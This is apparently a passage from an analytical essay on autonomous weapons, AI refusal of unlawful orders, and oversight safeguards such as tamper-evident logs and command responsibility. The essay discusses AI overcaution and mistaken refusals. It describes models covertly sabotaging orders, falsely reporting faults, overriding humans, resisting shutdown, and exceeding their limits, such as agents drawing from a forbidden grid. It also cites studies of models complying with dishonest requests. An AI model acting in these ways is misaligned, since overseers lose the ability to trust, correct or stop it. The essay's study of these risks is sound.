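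Civilians may not care that a robot's guilt is only simulated. Guilt did not stop the drone operator Brandon Bryant from taking part in further strikes, but a robot whose guilt reaches the maximum cannot fire unless somebody overrides it. Arkin and colleagues describe this as the ability to "throw down one's arms" when events turn out badly, and they think it is better than having no such mechanism. However, it would not have helped the five sleeping men whose deaths Bryant later called murder, because they were the intended targets.

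A greater weakness is that the adaptor reacts only to harm that has already happened, whereas a soldier who expects to feel guilty may hold his fire before anyone has died. In the demonstration, the adaptor disarmed the robot only after two attacks had killed civilians.

Making machines suffer would be a poor remedy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) accepts that shame and prison do not deter AI agents, but warns that an agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down. Teaching machines to talk about guilt does not solve the problem either. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), language-model agents with a simulated stress hormone drew power from a forbidden grid, then wrote of "immense guilt" and tried to compensate the others. But *From Apology to Action* (2026) found that neither compensation nor cooperative language was reliably associated with better behaviour across models. Arkin's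 counter disables the weapon without producing an apology.

Arkin left out compassion. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) summarises a survey by his laboratory in which 59 percent of respondents thought sympathy would be useful in a military robot and 49 percent thought guilt would. Arkin and colleagues explain that psychology offered few models of compassion to build on. They also argue that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war already shows compassion, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. This is a fair answer for the wounded man in the Apache video, but not for a healthy enemy soldier taking a bath, whom those laws do not protect from attack.

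### Whoever controls the code

Each coded rule has a field that records whether it is active, and the governor ignores inactive rules. Deactivating the rule about cultural landmarks would remove the only barrier to the attack on the funeral. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) points out that the parameters inside military AI can make killing civilians as a side effect more or less acceptable. Outsiders may also change these parameters, since *Warfare* notes that people routinely hack computer systems.

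Arkin proposes making people responsible for the rules as well as the attacks. The people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code would be responsible for the result, and the army would have to test the rules before using them. In the prototype's design, it takes two people to change the permanent rules, which come from the laws of war.

These safeguards protect well against a careless programmer or an angry operator, but they do little against a government that wants a massacre, because the government employs both keyholders and the lawyers who receive the log. Governments can also weaken soldiers' consciences through training and propaganda, but this takes longer and never works equally well on everyone.

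### What later engineers kept

Arkin said in *Ethical Robots*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that the Defense Department had given him little or no feedback on the finished project. The army's grant had been $300,000 over three years, and he suspected that the small sum reflected the department's level of interest. His later work on emotions turned towards civilian robots. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hoped to extend the guilt research to compassion and remorse in robots that look after children or the elderly. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes his research on how robots could reconcile competing ethical frameworks.

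Other engineers have kept the idea of a separate component that checks the rest of the system's planned actions. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes a governor that keeps moral reasoning separate from the pursuit of goals, so that people can inspect and challenge that reasoning. Its example is an AI therapy assistant. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise proposes enforcing social, legal and ethical rules while a system is running.

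In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) build directly on Arkin's governor and produce the closest descendant of his adaptor. They define "mechanical guilt" as a running total of a system's departures from its norms. Unlike Arkin's adaptor, their design can also count the violations that an action is likely to cause later, which is closer to how the guilt a person expects to feel holds him back. In a simulation of four agents crossing a shared space, the full version cut near-collisions from 18.7 to 2.4 percent of time steps, while the share of tasks completed fell from 96.4 to 91.5 percent.

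The method would be dangerous in a weapon, though, because it treats a violation as a cost. The software picks the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u)

where u₀ is the action the system first proposed, Ψ(u) measures how badly u violates the norms, and η is the strength of the correction. Suppose that full compliance means changing the action by 3 units, at a cost of 9, while the violation costs only 5. The software will then break the rule, at least in part. Arkin's prohibitions cannot be outweighed in this way. Batzorig and colleagues also concede that somebody has to specify the norms in advance, so they have not solved the problem of translating the law.

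*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an organisation writes the checks on its own AI agents, this does not establish what legal authority the agents act under. It proposes registering each agent with an independent registry, tying it to a legally responsible person and checking its actions against legal instruments as it acts. For a military system, the mission plan would be one such instrument. This could restrain a company or a rogue unit, but it would offer less protection when the government itself gives the unlawful order, because governments would have a central role in the registry.

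The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has paid for ways to measure ethical performance. It awarded seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it (DARPA, 2024). The agency specified that the programme would not design algorithms for such weapons, and the programme's manager said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) reports that cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point have worked with software that gives an ethical score to decisions about using autonomous weapons. The software is meant to train the officers who will use the weapons.

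## AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Arkin's governor checks each attack against coded rules, but it cannot judge whether the person giving the orders is a criminal. Robert Maples made that judgement at My Lai when he refused to fire his machine gun into a ditch full of villagers. Developers train language models, which are AI systems that follow instructions in ordinary language, to refuse some requests. A machine given Maples's order might therefore refuse it too.

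### The legal case for refusal

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard argued that robots should sometimes refuse orders. The laws of war require commanders to take all feasible precautions before an attack, such as checking that the target is military. If an advanced AI system could catch a commander's mistakes, using it would be a feasible precaution. Grimal and Pollard conclude that future commanders will have to use such systems and respect their refusals.

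Armies differ on which orders a soldier may refuse. An American soldier may disobey only when the ordered act is clearly unlawful. A German soldier may also refuse an order that violates human dignity or is of no use to the service, which would presumably include personal chores for an officer. Grimal and Pollard propose a common test for machines, which they call "robot rules of engagement". Several separate systems would each assess one question about the order. Together they would keep verifying the target and recalculating proportionality, and check for signs that the commander was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. They would reject even an order that complied with the laws of war if it resulted from human error.

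Refusing orders because they are motivated by anger or self-preservation goes well beyond a soldier's duty. If an officer orders a lawful attack on the artillery that killed his friend, his anger does not make the attack a crime. Self-preservation is hardly a flaw in a lieutenant whose platoon is under fire. A robot that refused such orders would spare some enemy soldiers whom the law does not protect, but few armies would want to use it.

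Grimal and Pollard's case for a veto also needs more than the duty to take precautions. A system with no power to refuse could still give the commander the information he lacked by alerting him to the school at his coordinates. To justify a veto, Grimal and Pollard would have to show that the machine's assessment is usually correct when it differs from the commander's.

They compare robot refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when the pilot has raised it too far. In a footnote they concede that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. But an anti-stall system takes control away from the pilot, whereas Maples took no control away from Calley when he refused to shoot.

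Some scholars object that a machine cannot truly disobey. Grimal and Pollard cite Tetyana Krupiy, who holds that disobeying an unlawful order requires agency and nuanced reasoning. Grimal and Pollard expect future systems to make decisions well enough to count, at first sight, as conscious. Their case doesn't depend on consciousness, because the villagers in the ditch would be just as safe if the machine held its fire without feeling anything. Krupiy's point about nuanced reasoning is harder to answer, because a machine that can't tell a prisoner from a combatant won't recognise an order to shoot a prisoner as a crime.

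### Asking a machine to cheat

The best evidence here on whether machines refuse wrongdoing as often as people do comes from experiments on cheating for small sums. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 of them. In the basic task, participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

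Some participants reported their own rolls. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. The figures below are approximate and were almost the same in two studies, of 597 and 801 people.

| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
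| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

(In the larger study people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for machines cover the half or so who did.)

Many people wanted the extra money as long as they did not have to spell out the lie. Commanders may do the same. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard found that superiors often only imply that they will not object to a crime. A general could tell a planning system to cut enemy activity in a district by 90 percent, and leave the software to work out that emptying the villages would achieve this. A machine that refuses only explicit criminal orders would not refuse that one.

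Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a language model. By their own account, the writers asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and often refused when told to cheat on every roll, even though they earned more if they complied. The language models seldom refused. Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent of these requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 percent.

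The models still followed dishonest instructions more often than people did when the researchers gave each group the instructions meant for the other. The same was true, by a smaller margin, in a task closer to real life, where participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. In both tasks, people carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest instructions. The models carried out about 95 percent in the dice task and 60 percent in the tax task.

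Köbis and colleagues explain the gap by people's reluctance to see themselves as liars. Many would rather lose the money than lie for someone else. The machine has no such reluctance, so nothing keeps it from complying unless its developers have trained it to refuse.

They then tried adding three kinds of warning: a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting under any circumstances. Each appeared either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request.

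The flat prohibition at the end of the request worked best, cutting the odds that a model would comply by about 99 percent in the dice task and 94 percent in the tax task. Even after a 99 percent cut in the odds, a model that used to comply 95 times in 100 would still comply about 13 or 14 times. General reminders that a developer could write once and use everywhere did less. GPT-4, the oldest model, was the easiest to restrain.

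An army that relied on such warnings would have to foresee each kind of atrocity and attach the right prohibition to every order, and whoever attached the prohibitions could also omit them.

None of these percentages transfers to war. The participants were cheating for cents, and developers have since replaced all four models. Newer models may refuse much more often, particularly if an order mentions killing. People would probably refuse less often in war than they did in the experiment, where no officer was shouting at them. At My Lai, most of the men who received criminal orders seem to have obeyed.

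In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A commander choosing between a weapon that sometimes refuses orders and one that never does may likewise prefer the one that never refuses.

### Choosing targets without an order

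A model also has to recognise an attack as unlawful before it can refuse to take part. In Drinkall's simulated crises, the models chose to strike civilian objects without being ordered to. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average casualty value of their attacks was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing between models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

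This was a test of judgement rather than refusal. A model that picks bad targets on its own might still refuse an explicit order to bomb a hospital, but it seems unlikely to catch its commander's mistakes. Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how military versions would behave, and says that strategic decisions rarely have one right answer.

Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 into a military version, Defense Llama, which proposes courses of action and analyses adversaries. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems that could help with planning and targeting. A language model in this role is a decision-support system, and it may lack the information needed to identify a request it should refuse, like an artillery crew given a false description of its target.

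A commander could also divide a massacre into innocent-looking tasks. One copy of the model could estimate the size of a crowd, another could plan routes for drones, and a third could schedule their maintenance. Soldiers can be fooled this way too, but they might discover the plan when they talk to each other off duty.

### One of the "many hands"

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its language model, Claude, to have, and the company uses the document in training. Like Forethought, Askell and colleagues worry that AI could end rulers' dependence on people who might refuse. So they want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally required. They want it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might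 refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

The document gives the model some tests of legitimacy: whether the person gained power by a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections and a free press still constrain him, and whether he is acting openly. A president fails all of them if he has postponed an election indefinitely, ignored a court ruling against him, and now wants help planning a secret night operation to clear the square. A police chief who wants help planning crowd control for a football match passes easily. Most hard cases fall between the two, and the model may have no information beyond what the person giving the order has told it.

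A few prohibitions cannot be overridden by any instruction or argument, including the one against helping anyone seize "unprecedented and illegitimate" control of a society. Askell and colleagues add that a persuasive case for crossing one of these lines should make the model more suspicious that something is wrong. If the training works, this is a sensible defence against a ruler who rewords an order until the model complies.

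But war crimes are not on the list of absolute prohibitions. An order to shoot prisoners in a foreign war would not normally help anyone seize power at home, so the model would have to refuse it using its general ethical judgement. Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to rules in most cases because rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. That is a reasonable policy for an assistant that answers questions about medicine and tax. The laws of war instead set an absolute rule against killing prisoners, so that a tired soldier doesn't have to decide whether it is justified.

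The document also covers less than the comparison with a soldier suggests. It applies to Claude models for general use, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The company also warns that training is imperfect and that the model's behaviour may not match the ideal. Any flaw would probably affect every copy of the model. The document is good evidence of what one developer wants, but not of what a military model would do if a colonel gave it a criminal order.

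### The law or the commander

A simpler proposal, often called law-following AI, is to train military systems to put the law above the person giving the orders. This would settle whether the law or the orders come first, which the robots' designers leave unclear in Forethought's coup scenario. The proposal is attractive because soldiers already have this duty, parliaments have debated the laws, and nobody has to accept a software company's idea of virtue.

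Designing a machine to refuse unlawful orders is difficult because someone has to tell it what the law requires. Before the second strike on the boat survivors in 2025, the admiral consulted a military lawyer. A law-following drone that deferred to the government's lawyers would presumably have fired. Letting the drone overrule those lawyers based on its own reading of the law would give it a great deal of authority.

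Law can also permit abuse. A ruler who controls parliament can declare an emergency, redefine a demonstration as an armed rebellion and quickly pass the necessary decree. Askell and colleagues note that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power and that laws may change to make them easier, so they don't want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on what the law demands. That protects people against a bad law, but it also means that a machine may refuse an order that a legitimate government has lawfully given.

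Following the law is probably enough for the narrow case of manifestly unlawful orders. International law forbids shooting prisoners even if a national parliament permits it, and a machine could refuse such an order without a theory of legitimacy. The proposal is weaker against a ruler who attacks his own population, because whether force is unlawful then depends much more on domestic law, which he may control.

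### Mistaken refusals

Criminal orders are rare in a decent army, so even an accurate system could refuse many more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose that 10 orders in 10,000 are clearly criminal, and that the system refuses nine of them along with 1 percent of the lawful orders. It would then refuse about 100 lawful orders.

| | Orders given | Orders refused |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 10 | 9 |
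| Lawful | 9,990 | About 100 |

The system would then make eleven mistaken refusals for every justified one. After a month of this, an officer would override the next refusal without reading it. Justified refusals would outnumber mistaken ones only if the system wrongly refused fewer than about one lawful order in 1,100.

Adding checks, as Grimal and Pollard propose, could make a system refuse more lawful orders. If any of five independent checks could block an order, and each wrongly blocked 1 percent of lawful ones, the system would refuse nearly 5 percent of them. If blocking an order required all five checks to reject it, mistaken refusals would almost disappear, but the system would carry out more criminal orders.

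The harm from a mistaken refusal depends on the situation. If a planning system wrongly refuses to prepare tomorrow's attack, an officer can ask a lawyer or do the work himself. If a missile-defence system mistakes an incoming missile for an airliner and refuses to fire, people may die within a minute. An army could therefore allow more refusals in planned attacks than in defence against incoming fire. Askell and colleagues point out that refusing never breaks any of Claude's absolute prohibitions, but also insist that overcaution has serious downsides.

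Under a government that does plan massacres, criminal orders would be common, so most refusals would be right. But such a government would also be the most eager to remove the system's ability to refuse.

### Declining and resisting

A machine that refuses orders seems to conflict with the demand that people stay in control of AI. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, whose overriding aim is that humans keep meaningful control. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft forbids models from trying to evade human oversight. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned to revise it by the end of the year and use the new version from 2027.

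Much of the conflict disappears if the machine only declines the order. The word "refusal" loosely covers several different things that soldiers did at My Lai and elsewhere, and those actions would have very different effects if a machine took them.

| What the system does | Human counterpart | What people can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the order and says why | Maples, who would not fire into the ditch | They can switch it off, replace it or do the job themselves |
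| Pretends to obey, but misses on purpose | A soldier who quietly aims high | They can no longer trust what it reports |
| Stops others from carrying out the order | Hugh Thompson, who threatened to have his crew fire on American soldiers | They may be unable to stop it |

Askell and colleagues want behaviour like that in the top row. For the current period, they put human oversight even above ethics, but they do not ask for blind obedience. Claude may refuse to act, but it should not undermine the people responsible for stopping or correcting it, even when it is confident that it is right. Their reason is that training may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing, and such a model might be just as confident. They accept that Claude should not undermine appropriate oversight even to prevent someone else from carrying out a bioweapons attack.

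This makes sense for an armed machine. A drone that fired on its own side whenever it detected a massacre would be terrifying because it would sometimes be wrong, even though most people would be glad that Thompson intervened. Soldiers' quiet sabotage is also a poor model. A convoy commander who pretends that his radio is broken may save lives, but engineers who found that their weapon had falsely reported a broken radio would have no reason to trust its other reports.

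A weapon that can refuse to fire is compatible with meaningful human control, because people can still stop it and lose only the power to make it fire. Commanders value that power too, and can keep it by adding an override like the one in Arkin's design. But the refusal is then only a warning, and its value depends on how the person who reads it responds.

Refusing an order may also save nobody. Maples kept his conscience clear by refusing to shoot, but Calley had other men who fired into the ditch. A machine that refuses likewise protects people only if the commander cannot quickly find another machine, or a soldier, to carry out the order.

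### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has already had a dispute over a developer's limits on military use of its AI. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic was willing to help the American military fight its wars but refused to support mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use. A $200 million contract collapsed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national security supply chain risk.

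In this dispute, a company refused to remove restrictions on its product; no model refused an order on a battlefield. The company said it restricted use in autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough to be used in them safely. At least on paper, the Pentagon's demand would be compatible with a model that refused only unlawful orders. The argument was over restraint beyond what the law requires, the kind that Orwell showed and that Shany and Shereshevsky fear losing.

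The courts have split. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of two designations Hegseth had made under different laws. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company.

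A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

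The majority's fear is reasonable. An army can't plan around a system that may stop working in the middle of a rescue because a request resembles something forbidden. But armies could test the system and agree in advance on what it will decline, roughly as they do with soldiers. A limit the supplier announces before signing the contract is also less likely to surprise anyone than one discovered in combat.

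The Pentagon's better argument is that the government should decide what AI systems refuse, because voters can remove a president but not the staff of a software company. If one company may refuse to let its models guide autonomous weapons, another with different values may refuse to let its models help defend an ally. Microsoft's draft would bar its models from offensive cyber operations, which governments sometimes have lawful reasons to conduct. But a government that alone decides what its weapons will refuse removes the check that refusal is supposed to provide.

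Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that even under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, though it cannot punish the company for refusing. That is fair to both sides, but it makes one company's refusal about as effective as one soldier's, since either can be replaced.

If every leading developer insisted on the same limit, the government would be more like a ruler whose regiments all refuse to leave barracks. Such unanimity looks unlikely for military work as a whole, since Drinkall reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta have all dropped earlier prohibitions on military use, though that doesn't mean their models would help with a massacre. A government could also download a publicly released model and train it to stop refusing.

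## Records, command responsibility and law around the weapon

A government that removes its AI systems' ability to refuse orders still needs officers to launch its weapons, lawyers to review them, companies to supply them and legislators to pay for them. Safeguards can work through these people even if the machine cannot recognise a crime. Most of these safeguards already exist in some form for human soldiers, though the majority failed at My Lai.

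### Logs that are hard to alter

A drone that cuts its data link may leave no record of whom it attacked or why. A log provides one if it stores what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, which version was running and who launched the weapon. Investigators could learn more from such a log than from a soldier, who sees only part of a battle and may lie to protect his friends.

The army that keeps the log also has a motive to edit it. Engineers can make edits detectable with a hash, a short code that a formula computes from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The code for each new entry also depends on the code before it:

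hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, H is the formula and hₙ₋₁ is the previous code. If an officer rewrites entry 40 to hide the deaths of a family, the code for that entry and every later code will change. He could recompute them all, but if a court or parliamentary committee receives the latest code every evening, his new codes will not match the ones it holds. The court or committee can keep the codes without seeing the secret entries.

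This method detects changes to the log, but it cannot show that the original log was accurate or complete. If the software recorded a farmer as a fighter, the log will still contain that mistake. An army can also switch the recorder off, or use drones that destroy their own memory when they explode. The best remedy is probably to make a missing log an offence in itself, so that a commander who cannot produce one has to explain why.

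*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require weapons to record the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they can expose a fault before it kills anyone. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill in June, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

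### Reports that leave the chain of command

The colonel whose brigade carried out the My Lai massacre also led the first investigation of it. Automatic reporting would make it harder for a commander to cover up such a killing. Whenever an attack met certain conditions, such as killing more people than predicted, the software would send the log to military lawyers in a different command or to a body outside the army. Arkin's prototype does something similar when an operator overrides it.

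An army can defeat such a system by defining everyone it kills as an enemy, because it will then never have to report a dead civilian. The conditions for reporting should therefore depend as little as possible on anyone's judgement. For example, "any attack within 200 metres of a school" is harder to dispute than "any attack that harms civilians".

Too many reports can be as bad as too few. If five lawyers each work 40 hours a week and together receive 400 reports a week, they have half an hour for each one. A commander who wanted to hide a massacre might want the software to report every broken window, so that the lawyers would have less time to examine each report.

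### What a court must prove against a commander

Records achieve little if everyone involved can blame somebody else. An army can prevent this by naming one officer for each deployment, who signs for the area, the duration and the kinds of target. That officer should have the power to cancel the mission, because otherwise the army could shift the blame to a lieutenant who had no say in the decision.

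Signing for a weapon does not make an officer guilty of whatever it does. Under the rule of command responsibility, a court can convict a superior of crimes that he did not order but failed to prevent or punish. The version of this rule in the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, fits soldiers much better than machines.

| What prosecutors must prove | If soldiers carried out the massacre | If an autonomous weapon did |
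|---|---|---|
| Forces under the commander committed a crime | The soldiers murdered people | Doubtful, because a machine has no criminal intent |
| He had effective control over them | He could give them orders and enforce them | He could launch the weapon, but perhaps not recall it |
| He knew of the crimes, or should have known | He received reports or ignored rumours | He had seen test results or earlier incidents |
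| He failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes, and they resulted from his poor control | He left violent men in charge of prisoners | He kept using a weapon with a known fault |

The hardest requirement of command responsibility to meet is an underlying crime, because the rule holds a superior responsible for crimes committed by other people, and a machine is not a person. A court could extend the rule to machines, but it would be simpler to treat the machine as a weapon and prosecute the commander for using it.

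Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court would then generally have to show that the officer meant to kill civilians, or knew that he would in the ordinary course of events. An officer who knew that his drone picked the wrong target one time in fifty, and used it anyway, would probably escape conviction there. A national military court might still convict him of negligence or dereliction of duty, so the responsibility gap is narrower than it looks, though these charges are much less serious than murder.

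Good records would help most with proving what the commander knew. The judge in Captain Medina's trial told the jury that it could hold Medina responsible for failing to stop his men only if he had actually known what they were doing. The Rome Statute also covers a commander who should have known. An officer who launched a weapon again the day after receiving three automatic warnings about it would find it hard to defend that decision under either standard.

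A commander might still argue that he could have done nothing more. In 2018 appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do from another country. The commander of a drone that has lost its communications link could make a similar argument, but that argument should fail if he deliberately launched the drone without a link.

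### Review before use, and current American policy

Legal review is supposed to catch weapons that no one could use within the laws of war. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. (The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from it.) But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. The United States never joined the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policies.

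*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest public version of the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy and replaced the 2012 text. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon that cannot stay within the limits its commander intended must break off the attack or request an operator's input. The military must also retest a system if its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning.

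The public cannot tell how often the senior review has been used or whether it has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either none had qualified or officials had granted waivers. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". A defence official told DefenseScoop (2023) that reviews under the new version had begun, but officials would not discuss particular weapons.

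The policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

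The Senate committee's bill would make the review a legal requirement, so a defence secretary could not drop it on his own. It would keep the vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, receive adequate data about it, and stop it or take manual control. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang points out that the testing office that would check these weapons faces a two-thirds cut in this year's budget request.

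Even a well-funded testing office could rule out only fairly common faults. Suppose a weapon completes 300 realistic trials without attacking a civilian. If its true error rate were 1 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of this result (0.99 to the power of 300), so the testers can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 percent. But if the army launches 10,000 attacks, a rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 100 attacks on civilians. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 flawless trials. They would also have to assume that the enemy behaves in war as the actors did in the trials.

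### Twenty seconds per target

A person who approves each attack might catch a mistake the testers missed, but only if he has time to look and information the software lacks. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described in the Israeli magazine +972 how approval can become a formality.

Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one stage it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army checked a sample, found about 90 percent of the identifications were right, and then let staff adopt the software's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man. He felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

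The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 60 in 20 minutes. Spending ten minutes on each would take him ten hours, so the pressure to work quickly is easy to see. With an error rate of one in ten, about six of the 60 will be the wrong people, and he will catch only the women among them. Because a person approved every name, a rule requiring only human approval would have changed nothing.

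Giving someone the power to stop an attack can fail for the same reason. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both men on board. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

An army could test whether its officers check targets before approving them. Airports test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. An army could add known civilians to the list of proposed targets, with a block that prevents any attack on them, and count how many the officers reject. It could also record how long officers spend on each decision. But a commander who wants 200 targets a day could still transfer the officers who reject too many.

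### Several suppliers and a watchful legislature

If one company writes the software for every weapon, a single flaw or a secret loyalty to the company's owner could affect the whole force. Buying from several suppliers limits this danger, as long as they do not all build on the same underlying model. It might also make robots respond less uniformly to a criminal order.

Trump's memorandum also calls for several vendors, but mainly so that the government never depends on just one. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system the military relies on, or block its use. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the offer to AI companies as closer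 collaboration if they comply with the Pentagon's demands.

It is sensible to stop a company from switching off an army's defences during a battle. But if every supplier has to accept the same terms, having five suppliers protects the army against bugs but does far less to protect civilians from the government.

Legislators can refuse to pay for a weapon, question officials and demand to see the logs. A government can respond by classifying the evidence or acting without new legislation. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the Pentagon's memo on the timetable says that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

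Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in 2026, is largely about strengthening this kind of oversight. Like Forethought's report on coups, it starts from the concern that AI could replace people who might refuse orders, as several South Korean commanders did during a constitutional crisis in 2024. AI companies are poorly placed to provide that check, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. The main proposals relevant to weapons are below, with how a government might get around each.

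| Forethought's proposal | Failure it addresses | A likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Log government use of AI and treat the logs as federal records | Officials keep no evidence, or delete it | Classify the logs |
| Automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to a court or congressional committee | Overseers find out too late | Define "suspicious" narrowly |
| Let whistleblowers in national security talk to Congress | Insiders stay silent for fear of prosecution | Punish them in other ways |
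| Help the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to examine military AI | Legislators lack expertise | Deny the auditors access |
| Require several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons | One official acts alone | Appoint loyalists to all the posts |
| Limit how much autonomous force one person can command | A few people control an army | Find enough obedient commanders |
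| Program weapons not to work in certain places | A ruler turns them on his own population | Change the map |

The limit on how much force one person can command looks the most promising, because it restores some of the protection that comes from needing many soldiers. If nobody may control more than 50 armed drones, a force of 5,000 needs 100 commanders, and each of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. The limit would have to be built into the weapons, since a ruler could ignore a written rule. It would also cost money and slow the army down in a real war. Forethought takes these drawbacks seriously and favours safeguards that do not significantly reduce military capability.

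Forethought also argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create records that other AI systems can search. This is an advantage only as long as the written reasoning matches what the system does, which can't always be assumed.

Forethought wants many of these rules in law because the Pentagon could rescind Directive 3000.09 at any time. It is optimistic because Congress has to pass a defence bill every year, which gives supporters a regular chance to add the rules.

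### When the government controls the logs

The objection to Arkin's safeguards applies to nearly all of these too, because a government willing to commit atrocities also controls the logs. It can delete the evidence of a massacre, or keep it and reward the commander.

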